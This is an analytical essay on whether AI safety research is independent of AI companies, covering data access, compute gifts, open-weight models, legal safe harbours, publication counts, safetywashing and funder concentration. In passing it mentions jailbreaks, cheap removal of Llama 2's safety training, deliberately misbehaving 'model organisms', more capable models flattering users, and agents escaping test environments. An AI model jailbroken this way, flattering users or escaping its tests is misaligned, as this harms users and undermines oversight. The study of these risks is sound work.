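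Meta's measures matter because experiments on Facebook's effects use ordinary Facebook as the comparison. If the measures made Facebook unusually clean during those months, the experiments would tend to understate the harm it does the rest of the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone is measuring their pollution. The country's tense election gave Meta an obvious reason for the measures other than spoiling the study, but readers did not know about them, although Meta did.

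Accepting Meta's conditions let the academics run experiments on the platform itself, which no outsider could have done alone. Their published results included an estimated fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left Facebook. If they had refused to cooperate, the public would have had only Meta's private research. The arrangement would have been better if Meta had been required to list every change to the platform during the study, which would have taken it little effort.

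Access has become harder to get since then. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) describes how fees at X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit made data unaffordable for researchers, how TikTok opened its data only selectively, and how Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many academics used. X told some researchers to delete all the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. Facebook threatened legal action against New York University's Ad Observatory, and X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, after each group collected data without the platform's help.

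The conditions on data access can also limit what a study can find. Platforms typically require academics to delete any post that the platform has removed, which protects users' privacy but makes harmful content look rarer than it was. In a newer project run with the Center for Open Science, Meta is to give four labs data about teenage users, but the labs can't ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers found that material close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5 per cent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers. The four labs could not detect such a difference from the data they will receive.

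Studies of how chatbots affect their users may depend on companies even more than studies of social media did, because people's conversations with chatbots are private and posts on X mostly aren't. The chatbots themselves are easier to study, since anyone can ask them questions, while outsiders had no comparable way to test Facebook's algorithm.

### The companies' reasons

Companies have serious reasons for restricting access, as the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed. The app that harvested Facebook users' data belonged to a researcher at Cambridge University. Chatbot conversations would be even more sensitive, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Removing names from the conversations does not reliably hide who wrote them.

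Security is the main reason for keeping weights closed, since anyone who steals them can use the model without its safeguards. Lesser forms of access carry risks too. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Some tests also require a version of the model that never refuses a request, which a dishonest tester could use to plan a cyberattack. Supervising testers also takes up the time of staff who may have no experience of doing it.

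Other industries manage comparable risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under strict legal duties. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work in secure rooms at a company's offices, or send in programs that examine the weights without copying them. They point out that a company's own employees may be the greater risk, because its competitors regularly try to hire them. But nobody has yet designed an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a thorough audit, and secure enclaves, which let people analyse data without seeing it, require all parties to be online at the same time.

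Security is therefore a strong reason to restrict access to weights and to models without safeguards. It is a much weaker reason for rules that stop academics from red-teaming a chatbot that criminals can already attack. It is also a much weaker reason to withdraw old versions without notice, because keeping an old model running costs money but doesn't reveal anything new about it.

### Computing power and the Nvidia gift

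Researchers who avoid the companies' models still need chips, and most of the chips used for AI come from Nvidia. On 14 October 2026 Nvidia announced that it would give $250 million of computing time over five years to AI safety and security research in the United Kingdom. The gift includes no cash and is for research on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. Most of it will go to the wider research community and a portion to Imperial College London and two new laboratories, according to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026). Oxford leads one of these laboratories, BOLD, which studies systems that keep learning and adapting, and University College London leads the other, SOFAIR, which works on open-source AI designs.

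Many of the terms were still open when Nvidia made the announcement. Its cloud partners in Britain will provide the computing, but *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the company had not chosen the partners or settled the technical design or commercial conditions. Nvidia also did not disclose how much each laboratory would get. A week later, Imperial had given no details of which projects or departments would benefit, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), an article in the college's student newspaper. None of these accounts identifies who will choose among the researchers who apply, which is the most important missing term for academic independence. Nvidia will be able to practise industrial selection if it makes the choice itself, but it will have little influence over individual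 projects if an independent panel does.

The size of the gift depends on how Nvidia prices it. If an hour on one chip costs $2.50, $50 million buys 20 million hours a year, enough to keep about 2,300 chips running constantly. That is a lot of computing power for universities, but far too little to train a frontier model. The gift is also large compared with the public money the British government announced for BOLD and SOFAIR, which together will get up to £60 million over six years, or about £10 million a year.

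Nvidia has less reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to worry about an embarrassing finding on a particular chatbot. But it sells chips to the companies that build frontier models, so it gains if businesses trust AI agents and use more of them. The programme includes work with OpenShell and Sentry, two Nvidia technologies. Alongside the gift, Nvidia plans to invest in five British start-ups, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Research on making agents safer would serve both Nvidia and the public. Using the computing to study whether companies should deploy fewer agents, or whether governments should limit chip sales, would better test the gift's independence.

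### Open-weight models

The simplest way to avoid asking for permission is to study an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Researchers can query it, fine-tune it and inspect its internal activity, and no company can cut off their access. The downloaded copy also does not change, so another lab can repeat the experiment years later.

Findings from open models sometimes apply to closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. However, researchers can't learn from an open model how a particular company's product behaves with its own training, filters and instructions. Downloading the weights also doesn't give them the training data or usage records, so they still lack the fourth level of access unless the developer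 publishes those separately.

Academics also depend on companies to keep releasing open-weight models. As of October 2026, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favoured open weights while OpenAI and Anthropic preferred to keep frontier models closed, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. There is a safety argument for keeping weights closed. One team undid the safety training of a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. American government reviewers concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but advised officials to prepare to act as the models became more capable. If governments restrict open weights, academics will lose their best way of studying models without a company's permission.

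### Public computers

Governments can pay for the machines that open-weight research needs. The United States has run the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot since 2024, and according to Lavinda's survey it was still offering computing to researchers in September 2026. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI joined the pilot as contributors, so some of what researchers get through it may still come from companies. New York State has a separate scheme, Empire AI, for its universities.

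The Isambard supercomputer at the University of Bristol, Britain's best-known public AI machine, runs on about 5,000 Nvidia chips, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Unveils New UK Partnerships at London Tech Week*. Buying chips creates much less dependence than accepting them as a gift, because Nvidia can't take them back if a Bristol researcher criticises the company. But academics have to share the machine with companies. Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* features a start-up that has used Isambard to make AI models cheaper to run. The government presumably counts that work as a success, but it is not safety research.

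The National Deep Inference Fabric is designed for a narrower problem, which is that the largest open-weight models are too big for most university computers. The project, led by Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation, runs these models on shared machines and lets researchers examine and alter their internal activity remotely. Casper and colleagues propose similar access for auditing closed models, but the developers of those models would have to agree to it and would need much stronger protection against theft than an open model does.

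Public computers therefore remove academics' dependence on companies for computing power, but not for access to models. A professor with free use of all of Isambard still couldn't look inside a closed frontier model.

### Safe harbours and legal rights

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or account bans when they test a company's system. Computer security offers a precedent. Companies used to treat people who reported flaws in their software as enemies, but the conflict eventually led to accepted procedures for disclosing flaws, and many companies now pay for reports. But the terms of some reward programmes still forbid the research needed to find the flaws, according to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*.

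AI companies have been slower to offer this protection. OpenAI's reply to banned researchers leaves the company's ordinary rules in force, so it is not a safe harbour. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under suitable ethical oversight. Deciding who qualifies would be difficult, because a criminal caught attacking a chatbot could claim to be doing research. Requiring researchers to register or get a university's approval beforehand would help, but it would exclude independent researchers, and Lavinda's experience suggests that some universities would be slow to reply.

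Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The code commits them not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test a model and publish their findings in good faith. It also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues complain, does not specify what that means in practice. They suggest it could range from queries with minimal information to full white-box access, depending on how large an advance the model is. Academics can apply to be evaluators, but the company decides whom to accept.

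Europe's Digital Services Act comes closer to giving researchers a right of access. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to share data with approved academics who study risks to society. In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues thought it unclear whether the Act covered language models. A chatbot built into a social network, like Grok on X, might be easier to bring under the Act than a standalone one.

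Academics who win access to data under the Act may still receive late or faulty data, as Social Science One did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that this could become a recurring problem as more researchers make requests. A regulator could reduce the problem by checking samples of the data against a company's internal records, which academics have no power to do.

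## Has commercial pressure changed what AI safety research studies?

Commercial pressure has probably changed what AI safety research studies, but the evidence is better for what AI companies publish than for what professors choose to study. Companies concentrate on a few safety topics, such as getting models to follow human preferences. However, university researchers share some of these habits, and a count of papers doesn't show why a researcher chose a topic. Former employees' accounts provide more information about motives, but most concern one company, OpenAI, and several are anonymous.

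### Who publishes what

Strauss and colleagues made the most direct comparison of company and university research, using 1,178 safety and reliability papers they found among 9,439 on generative AI. The six universities they included were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a free research database. OpenAlex has no papers by Anthropic, so the team also collected papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

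To find the safety papers, they searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "privacy", which roughly halved the collection. They then used an OpenAI language model to filter out about two-thirds of what was left. They also used a model to sort the safety papers into eight topics, with each paper assigned to one.

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit:

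*institution's share of a paper = its authors on the paper ÷ all authors on the paper*

If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers and the universities produced 3,578.

The companies' papers had about 120,000 citations, or 78 per paper, and the universities' had about 79,000, or 22 per paper. After adjusting for topic, a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1 per cent. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities, but Google DeepMind was the only company that published more safety papers than every university.

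The companies' most cited safety work is on alignment and on testing, mainly of models not yet in use. Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias. That may be too strong, because their study classified each paper under only one topic. They found that several papers on sycophancy were classified under alignment, and the same could have happened to company work on bias. They also observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be dealt with before release.

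### The gap in high-risk topics

Strauss and colleagues say that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI systems in everyday use. They searched for papers on eight high-risk subjects and found that these made up 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 per cent of the universities'. At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 93 such papers over the five years instead of 67. A difference of 26 papers is small for five of the world's largest AI developers, and the universities' share was also low.

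The gap also varies a lot by subject. The table converts the study's counts into rates, which allows for the universities' larger output.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
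| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The gap disappears without medicine and misinformation, since the other six subjects made up about 3.5 per cent of company papers and 3.2 per cent of university papers. Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, as one would expect of businesses whose customers complain about wrong answers. Commercial pressure may explain the shortage of company papers on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer. The shortage in medicine may instead arise because several of the universities have medical schools.

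All of these counts are probably too low. The search for medical papers used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could miss a paper about a chatbot that gives patients bad advice. The search for behavioural risks used words like "sycophancy", "persuasive" and "addictive". It found nothing from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, but it might have missed an abstract about "companionship". Companies and universities may also use different words for the same problem, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

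Two other results in the study count against the view that commercial pressure alone explains the neglect of safety research. Safety papers made up 16 per cent of the companies' output and 12 per cent of the universities'. When Strauss and colleagues had language models read the papers on testing, only 15 to 35 per cent dealt substantively with systems in real use. The share was similar for companies and universities, although the universities had no products to protect.

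The higher safety share isn't proof of good intentions, however, since companies need much of this research to make products that work.

### Profit or fear of catastrophe?

Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' priorities on both commercial incentives and an "ideology" of existential risk, which treats the model itself as the main danger. In their view, OpenAI's early research on how people use released models gave way to work on existential risk and profitable applications. Their data can't separate the two causes, because either would lead a company to study alignment and testing.

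One rough test for commercial pressure is whether companies study topics that matter to people who fear a catastrophe but do little for sales. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted by topic 80 technical papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Better ways of training models on human feedback accounted for 39 per cent of the papers, and mechanistic interpretability for 24 per cent. Three papers (4 per cent) were about whether AI systems seek power. One was about "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. None was about control, meaning ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it has bad aims, or about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other.

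Delaney and colleagues also asked how each topic would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful, so it does well on all three. Model organisms do badly, because a paper about a deliberately deceptive model may alarm the public and encourage regulation. It could also make the company easier to sue by showing that it knew of the danger.

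Commercial incentives seem to explain this pattern better than fear of catastrophe does, but there are exceptions. For example, Anthropic's researchers pioneered work on model organisms, apparently against the company's interests. The counts of zero are also unreliable. Delaney and colleagues corrected an earlier version of the paper because errors in their code had excluded relevant work, and their final search still missed DeepMind's research on cooperation between AI systems. They did not look at universities, so their figures can't show whether companies differ from anyone else.

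A count from late 2026 suggests that the neglect is widespread. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 34 papers a year (0.5 per cent) to 1,282 (6.4 per cent) and overtook ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72 per cent were about interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training. Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together accounted for only 28.

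The classification does not record where the authors worked, so it can't show that companies caused this. Academics presumably wrote a large share of the papers, since their careers depend on these conferences. They may have followed the companies' choice of topics, or researchers in both places may have chosen problems that produce a measurable result before the next deadline. The count also leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports, where research on control and scheming may be more common.

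Safety papers also use a narrow range of evidence. About 94 per cent relied on automated scores, and only 0.8 per cent used evidence from systems in real use, compared with 4.8 per cent of ethics papers. Silva found that none of the safety papers named Black communities and only eight mentioned race, partly because the study normally counted research on social bias as ethics. It even counted papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English as ethics research, although the harm came from safety measures.

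Ethics research stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of accepted papers while safety research grew rapidly. The conferences almost tripled in size, so the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 a year. But ethics research's share fell at the main technical conferences, to 4.2 per cent in 2025.

### Safetywashing

Companies could also influence safety research through the tests researchers use to measure progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how many safety benchmarks mostly reflect a model's general ability, a weakness that Casper and colleagues noted. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety.

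First, they gave 26 chat models a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. They combined the results into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models. Then they compared that score with the same models' results on each safety benchmark:

*capabilities correlation = rank correlation, across models, between capability score and safety score*

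A figure of 100 per cent means the models rank in the same order on both measures. Zero means the two rankings are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe.

About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. The correlation with capability was 82 per cent for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral knowledge, and 81 per cent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, are correlated about as strongly with each other. Correlations ranged from −37 to 33 per cent for the main bias tests, and from −43 to −28 per cent for tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. For resistance to sycophancy the correlation was −67 per cent, meaning that more capable models tended to flatter their users more.

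If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, even if the improvement correlates highly with capability. Ren and colleagues make the narrower argument that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that larger models won't solve anyway. A benchmark that tracks capability can still be useful for comparing two safety methods on the same model, although Ren and colleagues say that people tend to ignore such limits on a benchmark's use. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported a set of questions as a safety measure even though the questions' creators had designed them as a comparison for the real bias test. The 26 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may be different for current ones.

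Ren and colleagues say that companies safetywash for public relations, especially when they face pressure from the public or attention from regulators. They also say that researchers describe ordinary capability work as safety research to win grants, and that people tend to accept anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. They did not measure how often any of this happens. If they are right about grants, some of the distortion comes from funders who want more safety research, so it would remain without company money.

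A larger model doesn't automatically do better on the main bias tests or at resisting jailbreaks, yet companies publish little on bias and study jailbreaks a good deal. Jailbreaks are an obvious embarrassment for a company selling a chatbot, and that may affect what companies study more than how easily the scores improve.

### Publication review inside companies

These counts exclude papers that companies stopped from being published. The former OpenAI employee who described an "enormous apparatus" of review was referring to papers in general, but other accounts concern particular subjects.

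beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a WIRED investigation in which four anonymous people said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. They said this reluctance had contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

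OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Jason Kwon, a senior executive, gave a fuller defence in an internal memo. According to the WIRED passage reproduced in Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, Kwon did not object to discussing hard subjects, but argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes as well as study them. That is reasonable, but a government can't prepare for job losses that a company has measured and not reported, however hard the company is working on a solution.

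More specific allegations come from an article by a reporter named Sun, which Saunders summarises in *AI Politics 13*. Sun's anonymous sources said that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had killed or sidelined several studies, including ones on AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, long-run economic forecasts and how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions. Saunders points out that this was the only claim in the article to rest on anonymous sources, and that Sun also interviewed Lehane on the record. Some of Sun's sources may also have spoken to WIRED, so the two reports don't necessarily confirm each other.

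Former staff have had reasons to stay anonymous. For years OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. The practice became public in 2024 after one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign.

The former employees' accounts of technical safety research are more mixed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety staff whom OpenAI fired around the start of October 2026, set out their complaints in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say that until they were fired they could disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to consult outside experts. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development, which suggests that the company did not suppress all dissent.

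Korbak and colleagues complain mainly that the rules are unclear. They argue that if last month's normal conduct is now grounds for dismissal, nobody knows what is allowed, and they ask OpenAI to state how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. They have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct as normal. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI denies punishing them for speaking out and says it has not abandoned its safety commitments. It did announce its embedded assessors the following month.

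Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what outside evaluators published because they were worried about trade secrets, according to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI defended its cuts as protecting confidential information. Unless evaluators can list what they were refused, as Transluce plans to, readers can't tell whether a company has cut a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

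Companies leave some safety research unpublished for other reasons. Delaney and colleagues note that a paper on defending a model could help people attack it, and that a method that makes a model both safer and more capable would help competitors. Sometimes the researchers don't want to write a paper. A drop in publications is therefore weak evidence of censorship. Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, but Strauss and colleagues also found notable declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

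### What neglect does to academic research

When a company neglects a subject or withholds its findings on it, academics may find the subject harder to study. Unlike industrial selection, this can happen without any company funding.

OpenAI, for example, allegedly sidelined a study of how ChatGPT steers career decisions. A university team could pose as hundreds of students with different backgrounds, ask ChatGPT for advice and compare the answers. It could also recruit volunteers and follow them for a few months. But it couldn't find out how many real users ask such questions or come back later to say what they decided, because only OpenAI has those conversations. If the company had published its study, academics would at least have had a method to criticise and a figure to test.

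According to Strauss and colleagues, outsiders who want to study how AI models are used in practice must rely on incidents reported in the press and on collections of conversations that happen to become public. Companies do release some findings about use. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to analyse conversations while protecting users' privacy, but it covered only Anthropic's own app, not the products other businesses build on its models, so it can't show a professor how a bank's chatbot treats customers.

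These effects can build on each other. A doctoral student who picks a neglected subject with no shared data or standard test has to spend a year creating them, and reviewers have little to compare the result with. The student may reasonably choose to study jailbreaks instead, because benchmarks already exist and company papers on the subject attract hundreds of citations. The neglected subject then has fewer specialists, and so fewer people to review the next paper. This sequence is plausible, but nobody has traced it in an actual research subject.

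Secrecy can also mislead research funders. Delaney and colleagues wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid duplicating the companies' work and identify subjects the companies were unlikely to cover. A funder who can see only published papers may pay a university to rediscover what a company already knows, or avoid a subject that looks unpromising even though a company's unpublished results were good.

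When companies neglect a subject, academics can also have more opportunity to study it. Academics still publish on bias at every major conference, largely because anyone can test a public chatbot for bias. They have a harder time studying subjects that depend on usage records, such as persuasion and emotional dependence.

Strauss and colleagues propose that companies supply privacy-protected records of how high-risk systems behave in use. Approved academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand the rest. Academics could then study subjects that the companies had ignored. But the auditors would have to sign non-disclosure agreements, so some of what they learned might go unpublished.

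## Is money from philanthropists and governments safer?

Foundations and governments rarely have an AI product to protect, so the researchers they fund lack the most obvious reason to soften a study of one. But these funders have preferences of their own. A few donors with similar views pay for much of the work in AI safety, and some of them have ties to AI companies. Public agencies often reward academics for working with industry.

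### Coefficient Giving

The best-known donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it helped launch Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Between January 2024 and late 2025, it gave more than $205 million to groups and people preparing for very powerful AI, according to Transformer. That total includes money for non-profits and individual researchers as well as universities.

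On its website, CoRe Safe AI (Conceptual Research on Safe AI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, thanks Coefficient for its funding and names no other donor. Its researchers try to anticipate safety problems that AI systems do not yet show. Much of this work would be hard for a company to justify to its investors, and hard for a young academic to publish at a conference that expects experiments. Donors who fund theory therefore broaden the field in at least this respect.

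### A small circle of donors

The main complaint about these donors is that they think alike. Many belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Transformer describes a tight circle of such donors who fund many of the programmes that train alignment researchers. Staff also move between the organisations. METR, for example, has hired people from Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy (another funder linked to effective altruism) and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Funders and researchers often share offices and friends in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, so an idea that a few of them like can attract money and students before anyone outside has examined it.

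This is close to industrial selection, although the funder isn't a company. The extra money in Holman and Bruner's simulation would have distorted the field's conclusions just as much if the funder had nothing to sell. A foundation that fears a catastrophe may sincerely prefer labs whose tests tend to find danger.

Donors may have helped make mechanistic interpretability popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a lighter explanation of its appeal to academics in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." However, Silva counted conference papers and found that interpretability was also among the most popular safety topics in mainstream machine learning, where many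 authors presumably have no connection with these donors. The donors may have been responding to existing interest as much as creating it.

In their defence, effective altruist donors funded AI safety when hardly anyone else would. The researchers they supported worked on it almost alone for close to a decade. Without these donors, the field in 2016 would have been smaller and probably no more varied.

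That is a good defence of what they did then, but a weaker one of funding like-minded people now that AI safety is popular and students are plentiful. Coefficient could set aside money for researchers who think its priorities are wrong. It already pays for some criticism, since it is the main funder of Transformer, which published these complaints and disclosed the connection.

### Counting the funders

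A field can have many funders and still depend on the judgement of very few people. Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the results. The same sum works for research money:

*concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

Here *s* is each funder's share of the total. The answer is 1 if a single funder provides all the money and close to 0 if there are many small funders. Dividing 1 by the answer gives the effective number of funders.

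If five foundations each provide a fifth of the money for a subject, the squares of their shares add up to 5 × 0.2² = 0.20, and the effective number of funders is 1/0.20 = 5. If four of them always follow the same advisers, those four act as one funder with 80 per cent of the money. The sum then rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the effective number falls to about 1.5. An applicant can still apply to all five foundations, but if the advisers dislike the idea, only the fifth might support it.

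Foundations may also follow shared advisers for only part of their budgets. The middle row of the table shows the case where the four foundations do so for half of their money and decide separately about the rest.

| How the five foundations decide | Shares that act together | Sum of squares | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five decide separately | Five of 20% | 0.20 | 5.0 |
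| Four follow the same advisers for half their money | One of 40%, one of 20%, four of 10% | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| Four follow the same advisers for all their money | One of 80%, one of 20% | 0.68 | 1.5 |

The middle case is much closer to the first than to the last, so foundations can share advisers without doing much harm, as long as each decides for itself how to spend a good part of its budget.

The numbers are invented, and calculating the real figure for AI safety would require knowing who advised on each grant as well as who paid for it. Even then, the formula would miss one kind of concentration. Five funders who never speak to each other might reject the same applicants because they have all read the same books, and the sum would still be 0.20.

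### Donors with a stake in AI

Some philanthropic money comes from people with an interest in AI companies. Most of Coefficient's money has come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, but has reportedly moved much of that stake into a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, and Karnofsky joined its board. According to Transformer, Paul Christiano, the head of safety at the American government's AI testing centre, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient.

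None of this shows that Coefficient has favoured a company. Few people worried about AI in the early years, so it isn't surprising that they knew each other or that some went on to build AI while others gave money away. But if a laboratory that depends on Coefficient finds a serious flaw in an Anthropic model, its director may worry about how the foundation will react, and foundation money is supposed to remove that worry. Readers may not know about the connection, because conflict-of-interest rules usually cover money that authors receive from companies, not the investments of a foundation's donors. The problem will probably grow as people who became rich from AI shares give their fortunes away.

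Schwarzman's 2019 gift to Oxford raises a milder version of the problem. The gift keeps AI companies' money out of the work it funds, as Véliz told Times Higher Education, because Schwarzman's firm, Blackstone, does not develop frontier models. But Blackstone bought QTS, a large data-centre operator, in 2021, so it profits when AI companies rent more space for their computers. Schwarzman therefore has a commercial interest in the growth of AI, but little in what an Oxford philosopher writes about a particular chatbot.

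Much of the gift went towards a new humanities building, which houses the Institute for Ethics in AI. A donor who dislikes a professor's work can decline to renew an annual grant but can't easily take back a building. A large one-off gift therefore leaves academics freer than a series of small grants from the same person would. But it protects only the academics it funds, and other Oxford researchers can still take company money.

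### Government money

Governments can withdraw support for political reasons. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the budget of the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected most of the cut and provided about $8.75 billion for 2026, but the agency had already cancelled hundreds of grants in 2025. It also announced that it would not support research on combating misinformation if the results could be used to restrict protected speech. Strauss and colleagues found that AI companies publish less on misinformation than universities do, so some academics who study it may be able to seek funding only from private foundations.

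A researcher can also lose funding in a dispute that has nothing to do with the research. In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $400 million of grants and contracts at Columbia University over the university's handling of antisemitism on campus. The administration restored most of the money after a settlement that July. AI companies have never put that much financial pressure on a university.

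Public funders can also push academics towards companies. Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024), in *A study of industry influence in the field of AI research*, interviewed 90 academics in AI research networks at American, British and Australian universities. They found that national funders and university offices reward partnerships with industry. A researcher's promotion may depend on arranging one, and a network may get public money partly for bringing academics and companies together. Funders ask for research with "impact", which tends to mean applied work with a partner outside the university.

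Some of the academics had adjusted their research to suit industry, or described it so that it looked more suitable. Others depended so heavily on company investment that the risk they worried about was companies losing interest. Many saw their jobs as insecure and expected to move between universities and companies, which gave them another reason to stay on good terms with both. One humanities scholar admitted to building a research agenda "that could get funded" instead of freely following personal interests.

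Berman and colleagues do not report how many people made each of these points, and they recruited some interviewees through others. The interviews, held between May 2022 and March 2023, covered AI research in general, so they are only indirect evidence about AI safety. Still, they suggest a kind of dependence that does not show up in the funding counts. If a public agency pays for a project because a company has agreed to partner on it, Gnewuch and Ruas would record the resulting paper as publicly funded. Companies sometimes contribute to the public programme itself, as Amazon did with the National Science Foundation's research on fairness.

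### The New York centre

New York State has combined a private gift with public money to create a centre meant to test frontier models independently. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research in January 2026 and launched it on 10 November. It is based at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) lists initial funding of $30 million from a group of donors led by Tom Secunda, co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million from SUNY for research facilities.

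More than 80 scientists will take part, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). They will stay at their own institutions, so the centre is more like a network than a new laboratory. If it divided the $30 million equally among 80 people over five years, each would get $75,000 a year, roughly the cost of one doctoral student. The state has also promised operating money, but most of the scientists will presumably still rely on their universities and existing grants. Joining the centre won't end any funding their laboratories already get from companies.

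Their plans include formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), hardware security, alignment and the behaviour of AI agents. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, one of two interim co-directors, gave two examples in Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026): stopping agents from escaping their test environments, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, and working out how to evaluate companies' safeguards.

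The centre's computing will come from Empire AI, a $500 million project shared by New York universities and research institutes. According to StateScoop's *New York governor Hochul proposes AI research center*, the original plan was for $275 million from the state and $25 million from each of four universities. StateScoop also reported that a later $165 million was to come from the state budget, SUNY and three new members. SUNY names Secunda and the Simons Foundation as the private backers, and neither is an AI company. The centre's researchers should therefore be able to run open-weight models without asking a company for computing time.

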